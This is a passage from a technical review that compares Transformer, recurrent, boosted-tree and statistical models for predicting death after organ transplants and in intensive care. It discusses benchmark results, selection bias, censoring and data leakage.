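Nitski and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on UHN data from 3,269 adults who received transplants between 1986 and 2014. This dataset had only 63 input variables, a third as many as SRTR. The best model's AUROC was 0.807 for one-year predictions and 0.722 for five-year predictions, almost the same as in the US data. Charpignon and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness because the two healthcare settings are very different.

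The model had already learned from Toronto patients before the test, so the Toronto result doesn't show how well it would have worked there unchanged. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, a review, is therefore generous in describing the result as external validation. Comparing the model with one trained only on the Toronto patients would show how much the US data contributed.

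Charpignon and colleagues are more worried about the patients missing from both datasets. The records leave out people with liver disease whose doctors never refer them to a transplant centre, and those who die before a donor liver becomes available. Access to transplantation differs by region and ethnic group, so recipients are a selected group. UHN's data also lack race and ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether the model works equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

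Selection of this kind can create misleading associations. Charpignon and colleagues cite a study of US veterans with COVID-19 in which smoking and obesity seemed unrelated to death, contrary to other research, and attribute this to how patients entered the sample. The same problem could affect the lists of important risk factors that researchers extract from a transplant model. It matters less for ranking future recipients, provided that centres continue to select them in the same way.

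*Proceedings of the 2024 Transplant AI Symposium* describes DynaComp, a later risk calculator for the long-term care of liver recipients. A University of Toronto team developed it with a similar approach, using 267 variables from the US registry. A Transformer was again the most accurate of the preliminary models, with an AUROC of 0.77 for one-year survival, 0.711 for five-year survival, and 0.80 to 0.81 for the four specific causes of death. Death from any cause may be harder to predict because it includes deaths that have little to do with the liver or its treatment.

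Time since transplant and the ages of donor and recipient were among the variables that most influenced DynaComp's predictions. When a model makes predictions at every visit and the test pools early and late visits, its AUROC can be high partly because risk changes with time since surgery. Using time since surgery does not help a doctor compare two patients who are both at their two-year visits. Complex models do not always perform better on this registry's data. Gao and colleagues found that a simple linear score predicted graft failure better than more advanced survival models.

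### Liver data from around the time of transplant

Large registry studies without Transformers suggest how much any flexible model can gain when the record contains little follow-up. *Artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review, describes a comparison on 39,189 donor-recipient pairs from UNOS, the organisation that collects US transplant data. The models predicted whether the graft would survive for five years. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC, 0.654, followed by a random forest (an average of many decision trees) at 0.644, gradient boosting at 0.600 and a multilayer perceptron at 0.599.

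In another UNOS study, Kantidakis and colleagues reported concordance indexes of 0.622 for a random forest and 0.620 for Cox regression among 62,294 patients. Li, Jiang and Zhang cite this study as evidence that machine learning outperforms Cox models. The random forest did score higher, but a gap of 0.002 would make no practical difference to a clinic.

Smaller studies often report much better results. *Artificial intelligence in hepatology* also lists a neural network that predicted graft survival in 822 patients at King's College, with an AUROC of 0.94 at three months and 0.78 at 12 months. Part of the difference from the registry studies comes from the outcome being predicted, since a graft that fails within weeks has often had visible problems from the start. Small cohorts also make very high scores more likely by chance.

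Li, Jiang and Zhang applied a Transformer to a much larger group, 160,360 US liver recipients from 1987 to 2018, but predicted five complications (cancer, diabetes, rejection, infection and cardiovascular disease) rather than death. Their model, a TabTransformer, uses attention to compare columns of a table, such as the recipient's blood group and diagnosis, instead of visits. Numerical values such as laboratory results skip the attention layers and join the other data just before the output. The model doesn't process a sequence of visits, so its results can't show whether attention handles time better than a recurrent model does.

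The main contribution of the study concerns balance. A model that predicts five outcomes at once may do well on some and badly on others. Li, Jiang and Zhang therefore give more weight in training to the outcomes that the model currently predicts worst:

total error = Σ_m (1 − w_m)^α × error_m

Here w_m is the model's AUROC for complication m in the previous round of training, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the AUROC is 0.8 for diabetes and 0.6 for infection, the weights with α = 1 are 0.2 and 0.4, so errors on infection count twice as much. With α = 2, the weights are 0.04 and 0.16, so errors on infection count four times as much. This method reduced performance differences between the complications by 39%.

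A second procedure reduces gaps in a chosen fairness metric across groups of patients defined by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. The gap is the difference between the highest group value and the average of all groups. If the model flags 30% of men and 20% of women as high-risk, the average is 25% and the gap is 5 percentage points. Li, Jiang and Zhang report that the procedure substantially reduced these gaps for every complication. Whether smaller gaps are desirable depends on the metric. If men have more infections, forcing the model to flag equal shares of men and women would make its predictions less accurate for both.

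Researchers have also predicted cardiovascular events after liver transplantation with a bidirectional GRU, a recurrent model that processes a record forwards and backwards. They used insurance data on 18,304 US recipients, with diagnoses, drugs and procedures from up to three years before the transplant. Researchers could use such data to test whether a patient's earlier medical history adds information that the transplant registries lack.

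### Lung recipients

Luo, Możejko and colleagues (2026), in *In silico perturbations provide multivariate interpretability in predicting post-lung transplant outcomes*, report a clearly negative result. They used UNOS data on 43,869 people who received their first lung transplant between 1987 and 2022. They compared XGBoost with EHRFormer, a small Transformer modelled on the language model BERT, but did not include a recurrent model.

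EHRFormer treats each variable as an entry, so its attention compares variables, as in the TabTransformer, rather than visits. It sorts each variable's values, such as the recipient's creatinine levels, into bins from low to high, and adds a vector for the bin to a vector for the variable. Luo and colleagues pretrained it to fill in hidden values, as in BEHRT, then trained it to predict death. The input covered the waiting list, the operation and the hospital stay that followed, but included only the first and most recent values from the waiting list.

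| Outcome and years of transplant | AUROC, EHRFormer | AUROC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year, all years | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Death within 3 years, all years | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Death within 5 years, all years | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Death within 1 year, 1987–2004 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Death within 1 year, 2005–2014 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Death within 1 year, 2015 onwards | 0.56 | 0.62 |

EHRFormer did worst on the most recent transplants, which are the most relevant to today's patients. Its 95% confidence interval for this period was 0.50 to 0.62, so it may have done no better than chance. The interval overlaps with XGBoost's (0.58 to 0.66), so XGBoost's advantage in this period is uncertain. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model for each period, so each was trained on fewer patients than the model for all years. Practice also changed within the latest period, for example through wider use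 of machines that supply donor lungs with fluid and oxygen outside the body.

Luo and colleagues excluded patients who died during the hospital stay for the transplant or within 90 days of it. They did so because length of stay was one of the inputs, and since death ends a stay, the models could have inferred deaths from short stays. The AUROCs therefore apply only to patients who survived the early period. They might have been higher if the study had prevented this inference another way. Many of the patients who died in hospital had been on life support three days after surgery, so their deaths may have been easier to predict than later ones.

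They also discarded survivors at random until half of the patients in both the training and test sets had died. This shouldn't change the AUROC much, but it affects precision and inflates the predicted probabilities, since far fewer than half of real patients die in the first year. It also leaves less training data, which may hurt a neural network more than decision trees.

Accuracy also depends on when the prediction is made. When Luo and colleagues removed everything recorded during the hospital stay, the AUROC of XGBoost for one-year mortality fell from 0.63 to 0.60. With only the Lung Allocation Score, which the United States then used to rank transplant candidates, it was 0.53. A doctor deciding whether to put a patient on the waiting list would have to rely on the less accurate versions.

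EHRFormer was useful for exploring the data. Both models associated a longer ischaemic time, the period in which the donor lung has no blood supply, with better survival, although earlier research had found the opposite. Luo and colleagues changed this value in the patients' records to see how the predictions changed. When they also set the year of transplant to the earliest quarter of the data, a longer ischaemic time increased the predicted risk. A likely explanation is that better storage now lets surgeons use lungs that have spent longer outside the body. This analysis helps to explain the unexpected association, but it doesn't improve the predictions.

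Luo and colleagues suggest that the registry may lack the variables that determine long-term survival, such as detailed measures of lung function, scans and molecular data. They also consider that centres may report data inconsistently, or that survival may depend mostly on events after the operation. The similar scores of two very different models and the liver results from UNOS both fit the idea that the data are the main limit.

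### Kidney recipients

Zhang and colleagues designed TransformerLSR for the irregular clinic visits that follow a kidney transplant, but most of the evidence for it comes from simulated patients. They generated 1,000 patients in each of 100 repetitions, with three repeated measurements per patient: creatinine, the blood level of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and the prescribed dose. They compared the model with four others, none of which was a recurrent neural network. The comparison used the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the follow-up period.

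| Model | Type | 2% of patients censored | 59% censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLSR | Transformer | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| joineRML | Conventional statistical model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| MFPCA-DS | Statistical summary plus neural network | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| MATCH-Net | Convolutional network | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TransformerJM | Transformer | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Lower scores are better. TransformerLSR had a small lead when nearly all patients had a known outcome, but only matched joineRML when 59% were censored. Censoring in the real kidney data was even higher, at 74.5%. The other Transformer, TransformerJM, came last or second to last. With 2% censoring, its score of 0.52 was about twice what a model would get by giving everyone a 50% risk. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its output layer learned from so many visits at which nobody died that it predicted high survival for everyone. The choice of output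 layer thus made far more difference than the use of attention.

The simulation also left attention little chance to improve predictions by using earlier visits. The risk of death at any moment depended only on the current creatinine, the current dose and the time since the transplant, so older visits helped only to predict how those values would change. In the formula that generated the deaths, higher creatinine lowered the risk, the reverse of what doctors expect in real kidney patients. Two of the competing models also ran without the actual visit dates.

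Zhang and colleagues trained TransformerLSR on 1,238 real patients from Nantes who received transplants between 2000 and 2014. The outcome was a return to dialysis or death, whichever came first. They measured how well the model predicted the next laboratory values, but only illustrated its survival predictions with individual patients. For one patient whose creatinine and dose rose over the years, the predicted survival dropped sharply shortly before death. Such examples show that the predictions change with new results, but not how often they are right. The patients were also unusually stable as a group, because the study excluded anyone with only one follow-up visit and ignored the first six months.

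In *Temporal Fusion Nexus*, Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2026) studied 3,382 kidney transplants at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2000 and 2020. Their model uses an LSTM to process laboratory results and other measurements, and part of the LSTM's memory fades as the time between visits grows. An attention layer then compares the LSTM's outputs from different times. A separate Transformer converts the doctors' notes into vectors, and another attention layer combines the notes with the measurements. Because the model uses both a recurrent network and a Transformer, its result can't show which architecture is better.

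The model's AUROC for death was 0.86. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with an existing decision-support system, a random forest with about 300 variables. They report improvements from 0.94 to 0.96 for graft loss and from 0.74 to 0.84 for rejection, but made no such comparison for death. The older system's scores come from a different group of patients at the same hospital, so the differences may reflect the patients as well as the models. The model was also overconfident before they corrected its probabilities.

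Comparing versions of the model on the same patients is more informative. Adding fixed patient information to the repeated measurements raised the AUROC for death by about 0.10, mainly because the fixed information includes age. Adding the notes raised it by another 0.05. For graft loss and rejection, the fixed information raised the AUROC by only about 0.03. The repeated measurements mostly describe the kidney, but many recipients die of other causes.

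The notes alone predicted death almost as well as the full model, with an AUROC of about 0.85, but they did worse when predicting 360 days ahead. For shorter periods, then, the LSTM and its attention layer added little to what the doctors had already written down. The system can still be useful, because no doctor can reread thousands of files every week.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the order of events matters. When they shuffled the dates in the test patients' records, the AUROC for graft loss fell from 0.96 to 0.71. They conclude that the model makes good use of the sequence. The drop shows that the model depends on the order, but it exaggerates how much the order helps, because a model trained only on correctly ordered records will do badly on scrambled ones. Training a second model without the order would give a fairer estimate.

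*Enhancing post-kidney transplant prognostication* (Fan, Schürch and colleagues, 2025) used data from several centres in the Swiss Transplant Cohort Study to predict death and graft loss in the following year, and updated the predictions annually over 13 years of follow-up. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, performed best of the five machine-learning models tested. Its AUROC peaked at 0.797 for death and 0.896 for graft loss, so its typical results would be lower. Adding follow-up data to the baseline data significantly improved the predictions, which shows that boosted trees can benefit from a patient's history without attention or a recurrent memory.

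### The heart waiting list

The clearest evidence on the value of repeated measurements comes from a study that did not use a Transformer. *Benchmarking Waitlist Mortality Prediction in Heart Transplantation Through Time-to-Event Modeling* (Luo, Skandari and colleagues, 2025) used UNOS records of 23,807 people waiting for a heart. Since 2018, these records have included updates to laboratory values, heart and lung pressures, and treatments such as mechanical support. By the end of 2023, 73% had received a transplant, 8% had died while waiting, and 19% had left the list for other reasons.

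The study compared Cox regression, the neural network DeepHit and a random survival forest, which is a random forest adapted to censored data. Each model had two versions, one using only the 43 variables recorded when the patient joined the list and one using 77 variables, including later updates.

| Model | AUROC for 1-year mortality, data at listing | AUROC with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.76 | 0.87 |
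| Random survival forest | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| DeepHit | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The updates added 0.10 to 0.12, whereas the best and worst models with the same data differed by only 0.02. The researchers rebuilt four older models on the same data, and these scored between 0.69 and 0.75. On this evidence, a transplant network would gain much more from collecting better data than from replacing Cox regression with a neural network.

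The size of the gain is less certain than it looks. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test cases were deaths:

share of deaths = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

Cox regression with listing data had an accuracy of 0.78, a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40, which together imply that about 29% of the test cases were positive. With the updates, the values were 0.87, 0.76 and 0.42, which imply about 18%. The random survival forest and DeepHit show a similar difference. This suggests that the two versions were tested on different cases, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases.

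Timing could also favour the updated models. A patient's last recorded values may date from shortly before death, when the danger is already obvious to staff, while the values at listing may be many months old. A fair comparison would choose a fixed date, give each model everything known by then, and predict deaths over the following year. The researchers also censored patients when they received a heart. Because the sickest candidates have priority, these patients probably had a higher risk of death than those who stayed on the waiting list. Even with the updates, recall was 0.42 to 0.45, so the models missed more than half of the deaths at the chosen threshold.

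### What separates the better results from the poorer ones

The table lists the studies that predicted death, alone or together with graft failure. All of them cover solid-organ transplants, so they don't show how such models would perform after a stem-cell transplant. The AUROCs in different rows are not directly comparable because the patients, outcomes and time periods differ.

| Organ | Study | Patients | Record used | Compared with | Result for death |
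|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | Nitski and colleagues | 42,146 | Follow-up visits | Recurrent, convolutional and plain neural networks; logistic regression | Transformer first: 0.804 at 1 year, 0.733 at 5 years |
| Lung | Luo and colleagues | 43,869 | Waiting list to end of hospital stay | XGBoost | Transformer 0.61–0.64, XGBoost 0.63–0.65 |
| Kidney | Zhang and colleagues | 1,238 | Clinic visits | Four non-recurrent models, on simulated patients only | Individual examples; outcome includes return to dialysis |
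| Kidney | Kumar and colleagues | 3,382 transplants | Clinic visits and notes | Reduced versions of the same hybrid model | 0.86 |
| Kidney | Fan and colleagues | Swiss multi-centre cohort | Yearly updates | Five models in all | LightGBM first, up to 0.797 |
| Heart (waiting list) | Luo and colleagues | 23,807 | Updates while waiting | Cox regression, random survival forest, DeepHit; no Transformer | 0.87–0.89 |

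Models perform better when they use records that are updated over time. Those that use clinic visits or waiting-list updates mostly have AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.89, whether they are Transformers, boosted trees or Cox regressions. In the lung study, where the record ends when the patient leaves hospital, neither a Transformer nor XGBoost exceeded 0.65 across all recipients, though XGBoost reached 0.67 among single-lung recipients. A blood test from last month can show that an organ is failing, but no model can get that information from data collected years earlier.

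The Transformer's advantage also depends on the strength of the model it is compared with. Its largest margin was over logistic regression, and in the lung study it had no advantage over XGBoost. However, the lung study isn't a fair test of attention over time, because its records contain no sequence of follow-up visits. The Swiss kidney study does have such a sequence, and LightGBM performed best in it. A more decisive test would give boosted trees, an LSTM and a Transformer the same follow-up visits and report the differences between them with confidence intervals. For now, the main evidence for using attention to predict death after a transplant is the Transformer's first place in Nitski and colleagues' comparison.

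## Retrospective intensive-care studies, strong baselines and leaked information

Intensive-care records allow a better test of attention than transplant registries do. One stay can contain thousands of measurements, several large databases are open to researchers, and many studies predict death from the first 24 or 48 hours of data. Researchers have compared Transformers with recurrent models and boosted trees on the same patients. The differences between the models are mostly small, and how researchers prepare the data often matters more.

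### An early gain that came mostly from the inputs

Shickel and colleagues trained their Transformer on 60,516 intensive-care stays at the University of Florida and tested it on 12,674 later ones. It predicts seven outcomes at once, five concerning death (in hospital, or within 7 days, 30 days, 90 days or a year) and two concerning readmission. They compared it with four other models. One was the same Transformer given only the names and times of tests and drugs, without the measured values. The other three were versions of the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Two of these used a conventional table of hourly values, and the third used the Transformer's own embedding, in which every measurement is a separate entry.

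| Model | Input | Mean AUROC, seven outcomes | Mean AUROC, five mortality outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Names only | 0.734 | 0.825 |
| GRU | Hourly values | 0.869 | 0.930 |
| GRU with simple attention | Hourly values | 0.877 | 0.936 |
| GRU with simple attention | Transformer's embedding | 0.892 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | Transformer's embedding | 0.895 | 0.946 |

The Transformer and the best GRU tied on mortality. The GRU was ahead by 0.001 to 0.002 for death within 30 and 90 days, and the Transformer by 0.001 for the other three periods. The Transformer's lead across all seven outcomes therefore comes entirely from readmission. Changing the GRU's input from hourly values to the new embedding raised its mortality average by 0.009, while replacing the GRU with a Transformer added nothing. Shickel and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding may have mattered more than the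 architecture.

The version without measured values, such as blood pressure, still had an AUROC of 0.889 for death in hospital. Its input still included the drugs each patient received. Staff give certain drugs only to very sick patients, so the list of treatments reflects much of what the doctors already thought about a patient's condition. For readmission, this version did no better than guessing.

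The AUROC of 0.978 for death in hospital is much higher than in most other intensive-care studies, but the task was easier because the model made its prediction at the end of the intensive-care stay, using data from the whole stay. For patients who died in the unit, those data included their final hours. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records*, warn that by then the danger may be obvious to staff and an alarm may come too late for treatment. The Florida result therefore doesn't show how well the model would work after one or two days in intensive care.

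The comparison was also preliminary. Shickel and colleagues didn't tune any of the models, and they didn't include boosted trees.

### Benchmarks with stronger rivals

A benchmark is a dataset with fixed prediction tasks and shared code, which makes it easier to compare models fairly. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) built one, *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, from more than 33,000 intensive-care admissions at the university hospital in Bern, where monitors recorded most vital signs every two minutes. They arranged the data in five-minute steps and predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of each stay. For each model, they tried random combinations of settings, then used the best combination to train the model ten times with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights.

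| Model | Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Latest values | 0.890 | 0.581 |
| LightGBM | Latest values | 0.888 | 0.546 |
| LightGBM | Latest values and summaries of the first day | 0.905 | 0.626 |
| GRU | All steps | 0.900 | 0.603 |
| LSTM | All steps | 0.903 | 0.600 |
| Temporal convolutional network | All steps | 0.897 | 0.602 |
| Transformer | All steps | 0.908 | 0.610 |

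The summaries were the minimum, maximum and mean of each variable so far, and the share of time steps with a measurement. With these, LightGBM had the best AUPRC, 0.016 above the Transformer's. The Transformer had the best AUROC, but it led LightGBM by only 0.003 in a test set with about 185 deaths. Even logistic regression on the latest values came within 0.018 of the Transformer's AUROC. Yèche and colleagues conclude that boosted trees outperform deep learning on this kind of data, but for mortality this is true only of the AUPRC, not the AUROC.

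The Bern benchmark also tested whether models benefit from long records. In two other tasks, the models predicted every five minutes whether a patient's circulation or breathing would fail in the next 12 hours, using up to 2,016 earlier time steps. For circulatory failure, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.912 using only the current values, compared with 0.906 for the Transformer, and limiting the Transformer to recent history did not make it worse. For respiratory failure, a moderate limit improved the Transformer's AUPRC, but a very short history lowered it again. A model given a long record has to learn which of thousands of entries matter.

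The Transformer did worse in the COVID-19 benchmark. Gao, Zhu and colleagues compared 18 models on two patient groups, using a systematic search for good settings and ten-fold cross-validation. The larger group contained 4,255 patients from a Spanish hospital company, of whom 540 died. The Transformer's AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.851 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and 0.879 for a GRU. Its AUPRC was 0.383, compared with 0.568 for the GRU. CatBoost did better than the Transformer even though it used only the current values, while the Transformer could use the whole sequence.

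The reason for this gap is unclear. The Transformer had about three times as many learned weights as the GRU, and sparse records with 540 deaths may not have been enough to train it. But in the smaller group of 361 patients, its AUROC was 0.969, close to the GRU's 0.976. Nearly half of those patients died, often within days, which probably made the task easier for every model. The poor result in the larger group might also come from this particular Transformer's design. That result still shows that a standard Transformer can do much worse than a standard recurrent model, even after tuning.

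In *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an Irregular, Sparse Clinical Time Series Dataset* (Bui, Warrier and Gupta, 2024), boosted trees again performed best. XGBoost predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for an LSTM and 0.82 for a temporal convolutional network. The study didn't include a Transformer and covered only 7,910 admissions of people with chronic kidney disease. Both neural networks used a dropout rate of 0.8, so training randomly switched off 80% of the units in the affected layers at each step. This unusually high rate may have worsened their performance. The inputs also included diagnosis codes, which create a separate problem.

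### How far a simple summary can go

A simple network also did as well as complex ones on insurance claims data in *Generic medical concept embedding and time decay for diverse patient outcome prediction* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2022). The ten tasks included predicting strokes and readmissions for heart failure. None involved predicting death, and the data didn't come from intensive care, so the results don't transfer directly.

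Their basic network turns each diagnosis, drug or procedure code into a vector of 1,024 numbers. For each position in the vector, it keeps the highest value found anywhere in the patient's history, a step called max pooling. A weighted sum of these 1,024 maxima gives the prediction. The network ignores the order and dates of the codes. Adding an LSTM or a Transformer before the pooling step didn't improve the results.

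Accounting for time in a simple way did help in most tasks. Li, Dong and colleagues multiplied each code's vector by a factor that shrinks with its age:

new vector = original vector × e^(−at), where a = ln 2 / half-life

Here t is the number of days between an event and the prediction. With a half-life of 50 days, a diagnosis from 100 days ago counts for a quarter of its original value. The network combined three versions of the history, two with half-lives of 50 and 100 days and one with no decay. By contrast, encoding the date of each event with sine and cosine waves, much as Transformers do, gave worse results than the basic network in more than half of the tasks.

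Li, Dong and colleagues suggest that medical histories differ from sentences because one serious diagnosis can largely determine a patient's risk, whatever surrounds it, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words fit together. This explanation is plausible for insurance codes but less clearly so for intensive care, where a rising lactate level can mean something different from a falling one. However, a boosted-tree model can also detect such a trend if it receives the latest, lowest and highest values.

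The study also shows that the output layer can affect a comparison. When the models made their predictions from a special entry at the end of the record instead of using max pooling, the Transformer's AUROC fell by 0.040 on average and the LSTM's by 0.016. Researchers who had tried only the special entry would have underestimated both models, especially the Transformer.

### The choice of patients and measurements

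van de Water and colleagues, in *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, address a wider problem: each research group selects and cleans its data differently. Their software, YAIB, supports several databases and five tasks, including mortality. As *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) explains, one part of it translates each hospital's variables into a shared set of concepts and selects the patients. Another part trains and tests the models. Using this system, van de Water and colleagues found that the choice of database, patients and data cleaning often affected performance more than the type of model did.

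Two results for predicting death in intensive care at the same Bern hospital show why figures from different studies are hard to compare. The pretrained Transformer in *PULSE-ICU* (2025), using YAIB's variables, had an AUROC of 0.927 and an AUPRC of 0.530. The Transformer in Yèche and colleagues' benchmark had a lower AUROC, 0.908, but a higher AUPRC, 0.610. This could be because the studies selected patients with different death rates, which strongly affect the AUPRC.

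*PULSE-ICU* also compared a pretrained Transformer with an LSTM for predicting death in hospital. Their AUROCs were almost equal (0.880 for the Transformer and 0.881 for the LSTM), but the Transformer's AUPRC was much higher (0.597 compared with 0.522). More of the patients it rated at highest risk died, which would help a unit that can review only a few patients. Since the AUROCs are almost equal, the Transformer must have ranked some of the other patients less well than the LSTM did.

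This gain may not come from attention. In a separate task, identifying patients' conditions, PULSE-ICU scored 0.785, while an ordinary Transformer scored 0.674 and an LSTM 0.676. PULSE-ICU's advantage over the ordinary Transformer must come from something else, such as pretraining or how it represents measurements.

### Adding text and earlier medical records

Transformers have a clearer advantage with doctors' and nurses' notes. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* compares several models on MIMIC-III, using the first 48 hours of each stay. A language model trained on clinical text and then fine-tuned to predict death from the notes had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.823 for a convolutional network trained on the same notes. Without fine-tuning, the clinical language model scored only 0.831 and a general one 0.721. The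 study did not test logistic regression on word counts, which had performed nearly as well as a neural network with attention in earlier work on predicting death within a year.

The full system combines the notes model with an LSTM for vital signs, which had an AUROC of 0.855 on its own. The combination reached 0.891. It works by adding up weighted scores:

logit(risk) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the log-odds of death from the two models, rescaled to a common range, and b, w₁ and w₂ are learned. The contribution of each source is therefore easy to calculate. If the vital signs add 1.2 for one patient and the notes subtract 0.4, the vital signs account for 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 75% of the total contribution and the notes for 25%. For the typical patient, the notes accounted for about 37%.

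These shares are most useful when the two models disagree, which happened for 16% of the test patients. Of those patients, 28% died, compared with 4% of patients whom both models rated as low-risk and 67% of those whom both rated as high-risk. A doctor could then check whether a high estimate came from the notes or from the monitor. But the shares only describe the calculation, and the two sources are not independent evidence, because the notes may record the same falling blood pressure that the LSTM has already used. Averaging the two probabilities also gave an AUROC of 0.893, so the learned weights help explain the result but don't improve the ranking.

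ALFIA, another Transformer, uses text generated from a table rather than written by doctors. In *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) converted patient details and severity scores from the first 24 hours into sentences, which a medical language model then processed. They trained and tested ALFIA on 65,366 stays in MIMIC-IV and compared it with models that used the same information in table form.

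| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.871 | 0.503 |
| XGBoost | 0.889 | 0.545 |
| FT-Transformer, which compares columns of a table | 0.896 | 0.566 |
| Best version of LightGBM | 0.896 | 0.571 |
| Automatic combination of many models | 0.899 | 0.577 |
| ALFIA | 0.894 | 0.585 |

ALFIA had the highest AUPRC of these models but a lower AUROC than the best version of LightGBM. Its AUPRC was only 0.008 higher than the combined model's, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.552 to 0.617 and 0.540 to 0.609) mostly overlap. Wang and colleagues used a single random seed and chose the language model after trying several. The input was mainly established scores such as SAPS II and simple summaries of others. The study therefore tests whether a language model can interpret existing scores, not whether attention can find new patterns in hourly data. The comparison also lacked a recurrent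 model.

*Assessing the Value of Long-Range Medical Record Timeseries* (Parkes, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding older medical records improves predictions, using a Transformer called TransEHR2 on MIMIC-IV. One version used only data from the first 48 hours of the intensive-care stay, another used only records from before the admission, and others used both. The earlier records were of little use on their own and added nothing to the data from the first 48 hours. Versions that included old discharge summaries and descriptions of diagnoses did worst.

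A history of heart failure clearly affects a patient's chances, but by the end of the second day its effects may already show in blood tests and blood pressure, which could help explain this result. MIMIC-IV also lacks records of much of the care that patients received at other hospitals. Earlier records might still help at admission, when there are few other data, but the experiment can't show whether they do because it only compared 48 hours of data with and without a history.

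### Information from the future

Leakage means that a model uses information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. It can make a model look much more accurate in a study than it is on a ward. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) found leakage in their own earlier work and measured its effect.

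Their model is a graph attention network, not a Transformer. It represents a stay as a central point linked to one point for each vital sign or laboratory test. Each measurement is a link that carries a time and a value. Attention determines how much each link contributes, but the model compares only linked points, not every entry with every other.

The model predicts, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital. In the earlier version, the central point contained the patient's age, sex and total length of stay in intensive care, which is not yet known at 48 hours. Longer stays were associated with death, so the total could help the model distinguish between patients who had the same blood results at that point but different outcomes.

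Removing the length of stay lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.834 in one version of the model and from 0.840 to 0.820 in another. Uddin and colleagues caution that they also changed how the model scaled age and sex, so the leak may not explain the whole drop of about 0.02. The drop is larger than most differences between Transformers and the best competing models on intensive-care data.

Whether a variable leaks information depends on when the model makes its prediction. Shickel and colleagues' Transformer also receives the length of stay, as the time attached to the entries it predicts from. It predicts at the end of the stay, when the length is already known, but the same input would be a leak in a model meant to predict after one day.

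Diagnosis codes in MIMIC are a less obvious source of leakage. Hospitals use these codes for billing and statistics and typically assign them at discharge, once the outcome is known. MIMIC-IV lists them for the whole hospital admission without times, so a code for kidney failure or cardiac arrest could describe something that happened on day one or day ten. A researcher who includes the codes in a 48-hour prediction may be giving the model information about a complication that hasn't happened yet. Uddin and colleagues therefore left them out.

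The mortality task in the benchmark by Bui and colleagues used data from the first 48 hours, but 1,034 of the 1,441 available variables were diagnoses. These could have inflated the scores of all three models. They might also have favoured XGBoost, since a decision tree can easily use one very informative code, although the study provides no way to check this. The result is therefore weak evidence that boosted trees are better at early prediction.

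This problem doesn't affect every kind of diagnosis. A doctor's reason for admitting a patient is known from the start, and codes from an earlier hospital stay were usually complete before the new one began. Notes with reliable timestamps are also usable, and the study of the clinical language model discarded notes without them.

Data preparation can cause leakage even when every variable is legitimate. If researchers fill in a missing noon value with a result from that evening, they give the model information from the future. Gao, Zhu and colleagues filled gaps only with earlier values or, if there were none, with the median of the training patients. They also used only the training patients to calculate the averages for rescaling. The same person shouldn't appear in both the training and test sets, because a model could then recognise a returning patient. Uddin and colleagues prevented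 this by using only each patient's first stay in intensive care.

### The corrected model and its rivals

Uddin and colleagues rebuilt their study using 31,142 first stays in MIMIC-IV that lasted at least 48 hours. They trained the model on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on other patients from those years and on two later groups. MIMIC-IV does not include exact dates, so the boundaries between the periods are approximate. They also tested the model, without retraining it, on 54,696 stays from 205 hospitals in eICU.

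| Model | AUROC, 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.819 |
| Corrected graph model | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.809 |
| GRU-D, a GRU adapted to missing values | 0.870 | 0.894 | 0.892 | Not tested |
| Logistic regression | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.729 |
| Graph model with its old representation | 0.820 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 0.699 |

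Gradient boosting outperformed the corrected model by 0.007 to 0.011 in each of the three MIMIC-IV groups. The differences were small, but their confidence intervals excluded zero. The boosted trees used only six summaries of each variable: the last, average, lowest and highest values, the spread and the number of measurements.

In eICU, gradient boosting was ahead by 0.010. Uddin and colleagues also compared an average of five trained graph models with APACHE IVa, a version of the APACHE IV score, among the 48,184 patients who had one. The graph models reached 0.825 and APACHE IVa 0.788. Averaging five gradient-boosting models also gave 0.825, so the graph models' advantage over APACHE IVa doesn't depend on their graph or attention. APACHE IVa uses measurements from only the first 24 hours, but it includes the reason for admission and chronic illnesses, which the other models don't.

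The changes in the last row of the table improved the graph model most. The old representation summarised each variable with six numbers but didn't identify the variable, and it put all variables on a common scale. The model had only the pattern of numbers to distinguish a heart rate of 90, which is normal, from an oxygen saturation of 90%, which is low. Uddin and colleagues gave each variable its own learned vector and its own scale, which raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06 in MIMIC-IV and by 0.11 in eICU. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

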